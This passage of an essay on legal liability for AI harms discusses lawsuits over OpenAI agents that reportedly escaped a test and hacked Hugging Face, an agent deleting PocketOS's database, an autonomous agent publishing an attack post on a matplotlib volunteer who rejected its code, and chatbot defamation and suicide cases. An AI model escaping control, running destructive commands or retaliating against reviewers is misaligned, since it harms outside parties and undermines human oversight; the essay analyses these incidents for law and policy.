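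The victim usually has only some of the records. Hugging Face could see what the agents had done on its servers and announced the attack on 16 July, but it did not know whom to sue until OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack four days later. Even then, Hugging Face depended on OpenAI for the remaining records. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research also published reports, but a smaller developer with less public attention might have released nothing.

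Two proposals in Congress would make agents easier to trace. Senator Mark Warner's draft would make companies that provide agents keep real-time records for users to review, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*. The records would help a user like PocketOS more than an outsider like Hugging Face. A bill by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler is more relevant to outsiders. It would have the government's standards agency write standards to help companies identify the agents on their networks and "know exactly who's behind them", as Gottheimer told Axios in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). But the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, and an agent that has escaped from a test is unlikely to carry identification.

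### What a first ruling would settle

Two lawsuits could produce the first ruling on the Hugging Face attack. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The suit also alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and failed to rein them in (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The group wants the court to stop the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). In November, the state of California also sued OpenAI, which complained that the state's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc 2026, *California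 sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

Anthropic's models also breached outside organisations, so the complaint about being singled out has some basis. But it is a weak defence, because a party is still responsible for its own breaches even if others have done the same.

A court might dismiss the first suit without deciding anything about agents, because the agents broke into Hugging Face, not the law group, and courts often dismiss claims by people who have not themselves lost anything. California does not have that problem, because a state can enforce its own laws on behalf of the public. Either case could also settle, as the Therac-25 lawsuits did, without a ruling on what the law requires.

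If a judge does decide, the most useful point to settle would be what OpenAI had to know. California's computer crime law, like the federal one, mainly covers people who act knowingly. A court could hold that a company acts knowingly if it keeps running agents after learning that they escape, even if it doesn't know where they will go next. That would close much of the gap Weil describes, at least for companies that have had a warning. If the court instead required knowledge of the particular break-in, plaintiffs would have to rely on negligence law, under which purely financial losses are hard to recover.

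A trial judge's ruling would not bind other courts, and even a California Supreme Court decision on state law would not change the federal statute. Such a decision would still influence companies, because most leading American developers are based in California.

A ruling against OpenAI would also leave open how to divide responsibility between companies. OpenAI alone built the models, set the task, chose the safeguards and supervised the test. At PocketOS, one company had made the model, another had made the coding tool and a third, Railway, hosted the data, while PocketOS had put the agent to work. The ruling would give little guidance on which of those four should have paid if Railway had been unable to recover the data.

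## Whether harm done through text is a different case

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran commands on other people's servers, whereas a text system, such as a chatbot, only produces words for somebody to read. It usually does so because a person asked, and someone normally has to choose to act on the words before they cause harm. If a chatbot recommends an unsafe ladder, nobody falls until a person decides to climb it. By contrast, nobody asked the munition that misidentified a bus as a rocket launcher to attack that vehicle, and nobody had to approve the attack before it dived.

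Companies that run text systems can argue that the person who read the answer could have ignored it but chose to act on it, and is therefore responsible for what followed. A maker of weapons that fire without a human trigger can't make that argument.

The argument works better for injuries and lost money than for damage to a reputation. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes the case of Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler who is suing Google in Ontario because its AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. The summary damaged MacIsaac's reputation as soon as a reader believed it, even if that reader took no action.

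### When another person's choice breaks the chain

Lawyers call a free human choice an intervening act when it comes between a first cause and the harm. It can shift responsibility away from whoever acted earlier. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré thought the choice had to be free, deliberate and informed to have this effect. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the supplier's manslaughter conviction because an informed adult had chosen to inject.

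Civil courts are more willing to hold someone liable for harm that came about through another person's later choice, especially if that choice was foreseeable. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders on a training exercise escaped from an island at night while the officers in charge were in bed, and damaged a yacht. The boys chose to leave by water, but that was the obvious way off the island, and the House of Lords ruled that the Home Office could be liable.

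The same reasoning applies to harm done through words. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city, and broadcast clues to his location. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station, although the station had not told anyone to speed.

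A choice also counts for less if the person who made it was a child or in crisis. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a factory worker became severely depressed after a machine struck him on the head, and he killed himself six years later. The House of Lords held his employer liable for his death because his depression from the accident had impaired his judgement.

Sometimes readers cannot check what a text tells them. A pilot flying in cloud can't compare the chart with the mountain, and American courts have treated aeronautical charts as products, which makes the mapmaker strictly liable for defects. They have not extended that rule to ordinary books. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people used an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which to eat, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled for the publisher. It compared a chart to a compass and the encyclopedia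 to a book about how to use one, and found that publishers have no duty to investigate what their authors write. A chatbot's developer could hardly rely on that last reason, since no outside author wrote the answer.

### The same wrong dose on a screen and in a pump

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to calculate insulin doses. A patient's blood sugar is 270 and should be 150, and one unit of insulin lowers it by 30. The correct dose is (270 − 150) ÷ 30, or 4 units. The model misreads the 30 as a 3 and calculates a dose of 40 units, ten times the correct amount, which could easily kill the patient.

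In one version of the case, the model displays "40 units" on a screen, and a nurse reads it and injects that much insulin. In the other, the model sends the number to a pump, which delivers the insulin while the nurse is with somebody else.

The nurse's position changes most. With the screen, she makes the last decision, and 40 units ought to look strange on a ward where such doses rarely exceed ten. If a reasonable nurse would have checked the dose and she didn't, she was negligent. She could also be prosecuted. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, overrode the safeguards on an automated medicine cabinet and gave a patient the wrong drug, and the patient died. A jury convicted her in 2022 of criminally negligent homicide, and she received three years' probation. The hospital settled with the family and was not prosecuted. With the pump, the nurse's last act is to connect it. She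 never chooses a dose, so she is to blame only if she ignores an alarm or skips a check that is part of her job.

The hospital normally has to pay for the nurse's carelessness, and it may also have been careless itself, for instance by dropping a rule that a second nurse must check every insulin dose. With the pump, there may be no careless employee at the bedside, so the family's lawyers would look at how the hospital chose the pump and set it up. The hospital was negligent if its staff left the maximum dose at 100 units when 15 would have been ample, but it may owe nothing if they followed the manufacturer's instructions.

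The developer made the same mistake in both versions, after the same tests. In the screen version, it can argue that the nurse's injection was an intervening act. That argument should succeed if the nurse realised that 40 was wrong and gave it anyway, but fail if she trusted the figure, because the software exists so that nurses can rely on it, and a developer has to expect that some of them will be tired or rushed. The court would probably divide the damages between the developer and the hospital. In the pump version, no nurse gives the injection, so the developer can't make this argument. The family can also argue, under the product liability rules, that a reasonable design would have refused a dose so far outside the normal range.

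How much the nurse's choice excuses the developer also depends on what the screen shows. If it shows the three figures behind the dose, she can spot the 3. If it shows only the dose, she must redo the calculation or trust the result. This difference matters in American law. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that makes recommendations to health professionals is not a medical device if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that controls an insulin pump.

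A diabetic at home who asks a chatbot the same question also makes a choice, but has no training and no second nurse. Unless the developer has clearly warned people not to use the chatbot for this, it would be odd to give the patient's decision as much weight as a professional's.

### Readers who could have checked

Companies often argue that the reader should have verified the answer. Air Canada did so in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. According to its answer, he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. The airline did not allow this and refused him a refund.

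The airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions failed, but it had a better one, described by the law firm Pinsent Masons: the chatbot's message linked to a page with the correct rule. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). Air Canada said it would comply. The decision does not bind other courts, but they seem to have little reason to disagree. Moffatt chose to buy the ticket without following the link, and the company had provided the chatbot so that customers would buy tickets without needing to follow such links.

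In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports that the answer falsely said that Mark Walters, a radio host, was a party to the case and had been accused of financial misconduct. The real complaint did not mention him. Walters sued for defamation in *Walters v. OpenAI*, and on 19 May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

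The judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) points to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can be inaccurate, and to Riehl's admission that he did not believe the answer. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. According to Mealey's' *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025), he could not prove this.

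Riehl is the ideal intervening person because he could check what he read, did so, and published nothing. The ruling is therefore a weak guide to cases in which readers believe what they read. It also comes from a trial court, and a Delaware judge has since let a similar claim go ahead. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Robby Starbuck accuses Google of defaming him through its Bard chatbot, which allegedly produced false accusations of sexual assault. Judge Meghan Adams decided in July 2026 that ordinary defamation law governs the early stages of the case. She also declined to rule out Starbuck's theory that Google had deliberately biased the system against him, although his source for it was the chatbot. At that stage a judge generally has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, but Starbuck will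 need better evidence at trial.

The Munich Regional Court I (2026) took a much stricter view than the Georgia judge. In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam". The AI Overview, Google's summary above the search results, began with "yes" and described subscription traps and bills for phone calls that never took place. The software had confused the publisher and its subsidiary with unrelated companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that mentioned neither publisher. Their lawyer complained on 2 February, and Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address. The lawyer then used Google's online form, but a search on 10 February still produced much the same text.

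The judgment of 28 May forbids Google to repeat most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google had argued that users know they shouldn't blindly trust AI and can follow the links. In response, the judges cited a rule from German press law. A newspaper is liable for a front-page headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The judges added that a summary would be of little use if everyone had to verify it.

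Evidence suggests that checking would often not have helped. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites a test by the startup Oumi in which 91% of AI Overviews were correct, but the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct ones. A reader who followed the links would have found no support for many true statements, so could not have used the links to pick out the false ones.

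The German and Georgian decisions conflict less than they seem to. Riehl was one expert reader who had the original document, whereas anyone in Germany might have seen the overview. ChatGPT came with warnings, but the Munich judges found none in the overview. The claims also differed. Walters sought damages and had to prove that the company acted with malice, while the publishers sought an order to stop the false statements, for which German law does not require proof of fault.

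The other distinguishing feature of text systems, that a user requests the output, has not helped developers much either. A different chamber of the Munich court had already considered it in a copyright case, LG München I (2025), after a language model reproduced protected text. The judges accepted that responsibility could pass to a user who provokes the output, but not to one who types a simple prompt. An appeal is pending. The principle seems sensible outside copyright too, because it distinguishes someone who spends an hour tricking a chatbot into writing a libel, and is its real author, from someone like Moffatt, who only asked about a fare.

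### A boy and a chatbot

Sewell Setzer was fourteen and lived in Florida. He talked for months with chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose bots play fictional characters, and became deeply attached to one of them. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google.

American courts have traditionally treated a suicide as the victim's own act, which breaks the chain of causation. That rule makes least sense for a child in distress, and the company knew that teenagers used its app. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that she treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury has decided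 whether the app was defective or caused the boy's death. The ruling establishes only that such a claim can get past the first stage.

The judge's distinction works well for some features. A missing age check is a defect whatever the bots write. The distinction works less well for a bot that is too affectionate, or that stays in character when a child mentions suicide, because the company designed that behaviour but it consists entirely of words.

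### Free speech

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protected what its bots wrote, a defence that a pump maker does not have. Parents have lost earlier cases because of this defence. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California court dismissed a claim against Ozzy Osbourne and his record company by the parents of a young man who had killed himself after listening to Osbourne's songs.

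Judge Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech, though she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. Even if the output is speech, a song is a poor comparison. Osbourne recorded the same words for everybody and could not know who was listening, whereas a chatbot composes each reply for one person, using what that person has just typed. Its developer can therefore build it to recognise a crisis and respond.

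The judges in Munich, weighing free expression under German law, gave an AI-generated opinion less protection than a person's because it came from an algorithm rather than anyone's conviction, and because offering it was mainly a business activity. The second reason is unpersuasive, because newspapers are businesses too. The first is better, but it leaves out readers' interests. If developers had to pay for every mistaken answer, they might stop their systems from discussing medicine at all, and people who cannot afford a doctor would lose a useful source of information.

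Free speech can be a limited defence for harm done through text. It has never protected everything that people do with words, and the judges in *Weirum* rejected the radio station's free speech defence. The case for protection is strong when a chatbot discusses politics or helps to write a novel. It is much weaker when the chatbot gives a ticket price or a dose of insulin, because the reader wants a correct figure rather than self-expression.

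### Immunity for other people's words

The other defence specific to text protects companies that carry what others write. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects a website from being treated as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". If a customer libels a plumber in an online review, the plumber can sue the customer but not the review site. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives hosting companies a narrower protection, which they can lose if they know of illegal content and leave it up.

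A chatbot's answers are hard to fit into this scheme. Section 230 counts anyone who helped to create or develop information, even "in part", as its provider, and a chatbot's developer surely helps to create its answers. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a website lost its immunity for questions that it had written and required its users to answer. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI-generated text would fall outside the protection, but his remark was not a ruling, and no American appeals court appears to have settled the point.

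PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains why German judges denied Google this protection. The overview used its own words and structure, and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The judges also noted that the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked pages had not written the false statements. Google could check an overview against its sources without contacting anyone, which it cannot do with the whole internet.

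Four days later, on 1 June, a Berlin court decided a trademark case the other way. Users who searched for imitations of certain perfumes saw AI-generated answers that mentioned the brand names and linked to cheaper alternatives. According to The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*, the judges saw this as a new way of presenting search results and thought an average user would realise that the information came from other websites. The courts disagreed partly because the facts differed, since other sites did sell the cheaper perfumes, whereas the Munich overview had invented a connection. But the two courts also made different assumptions about how people read these summaries, and a higher court will have to choose between them. According to Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, the Munich decision is an interim injunction.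 It is not yet final, and UTS (2026), an Australian university, reports that Google will appeal.

The free speech and immunity defences are hard to combine, because the first treats the output as the company's own expression and the second requires the words to be somebody else's. Schneier complains that internet companies have long relied on both. That complaint is fair to a company whose software writes the sentences, but not quite fair to a newspaper that prints readers' comments on its website, because choosing which comments to keep is an editorial decision about words that other people wrote.

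### Commands are text too

An AI agent works by producing text. When the agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database, its model generated a short written command and other software ran it. If the model had displayed the same command in a chat window, nothing would have happened until a person ran it. In the insulin example, the model's output is "40 units" whether it goes to a screen or to a pump. Whether that output counts as advice or as an action depends on what somebody has connected the model to.

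The special defences for speech should stop where text is connected to a machine that acts on it. American courts already treat computer code in roughly this way. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which concerned a program for unlocking copy-protected films, a federal appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld restrictions on the program because of what it made computers do. A command that deletes a database communicates almost nothing, and the database's owner cares only about the deletion.

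In February 2026 an agent caused trouble through text alone. Under the name crabby-rathbun, it submitted code to matplotlib, a free charting library that volunteers help maintain. One volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code because the project does not accept contributions from autonomous agents. The agent then published a blog post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", which accused him of insecurity and of protecting a fiefdom. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) describes this as harm to a person who was not a user of the system.

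Text usually differs from action in that a human triggers it and someone has to act on it before it does harm. Neither was true of this post. Manita and Amari class the agent as autonomous, so on their account the post had no human trigger, and people only had to read it for it to hurt Shambaugh's reputation. A volunteer at SymPy, another project the agent had approached, complained that in such a case "no human will be held accountable for what it's doing".

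That may be true in practice, but it is not obviously the law. Somebody set the agent up and gave it the means to publish. If Shambaugh sued, he could ask a court to order the companies that hosted the account to identify that person. He would then have to show that the person was at least careless in letting an agent publish posts about real people that nobody had read, which seems arguable. The content of the post would be a bigger obstacle, because American defamation law covers false statements of fact, and calling someone insecure is an opinion. A human blogger who wrote the same post would probably have escaped liability too. Shambaugh would have had a much better claim if the agent had falsely accused him of taking bribes. Section 230 would probably protect the website that hosted the post in either case.

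Manita and Amari distinguish four ways of using AI in software projects: a person may write code with its help, submit code it has generated, approve an agent's work, or let the agent submit work without approval. This division is more useful than the one between text and action because it depends on whether anyone looks at the output before it takes effect. An agent that drafts an angry post for its user to read is like a chatbot, while one that publishes the post itself is closer to the pump.

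A programmer who has clicked "allow" on two hundred harmless commands may approve the next one without reading it, much as Uber's safety driver stopped watching the road. If the developer knows that people do this, the click should excuse the developer no more than the trusting nurse does, even though it might look like an intervening act in law. The reader's choice deserves weight when the reader has the information, ability and time to judge what the machine has produced.

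The table compares four kinds of machine on these points. The last column gives the usual position, and individual cases can differ.

| Machine | Human trigger for the harmful act | Person in between | Typical harm | Who pays now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | None after launch; the weapon attacks what fits its target profile | None, unless a supervisor has time to stop it | Death, injury, destroyed property | Often nobody; the state if it broke the law of war, or if it chooses to pay |
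| Faulty device, such as a radiotherapy machine or pump | None for the harm itself, though someone may have started an ordinary treatment | Usually none | Injury or death | The manufacturer or hospital, often through a settlement |
| AI agent | None for the harmful act, though someone gave it a task | None, unless a person must approve each step | Lost data, break-ins, financial loss, sometimes damaged reputations | Mostly the victim, unless a contract covers the loss or the victim can prove negligence |
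| Chatbot | A person's question prompts the answer, but does not ask for the harm | The reader, whose choice counts for less if the reader is a child, in crisis or unable to check | Financial loss, damaged reputations, sometimes injury or suicide | The business that deployed it, if a customer relied on a wrong answer; developers in some settlements; otherwise the victim |
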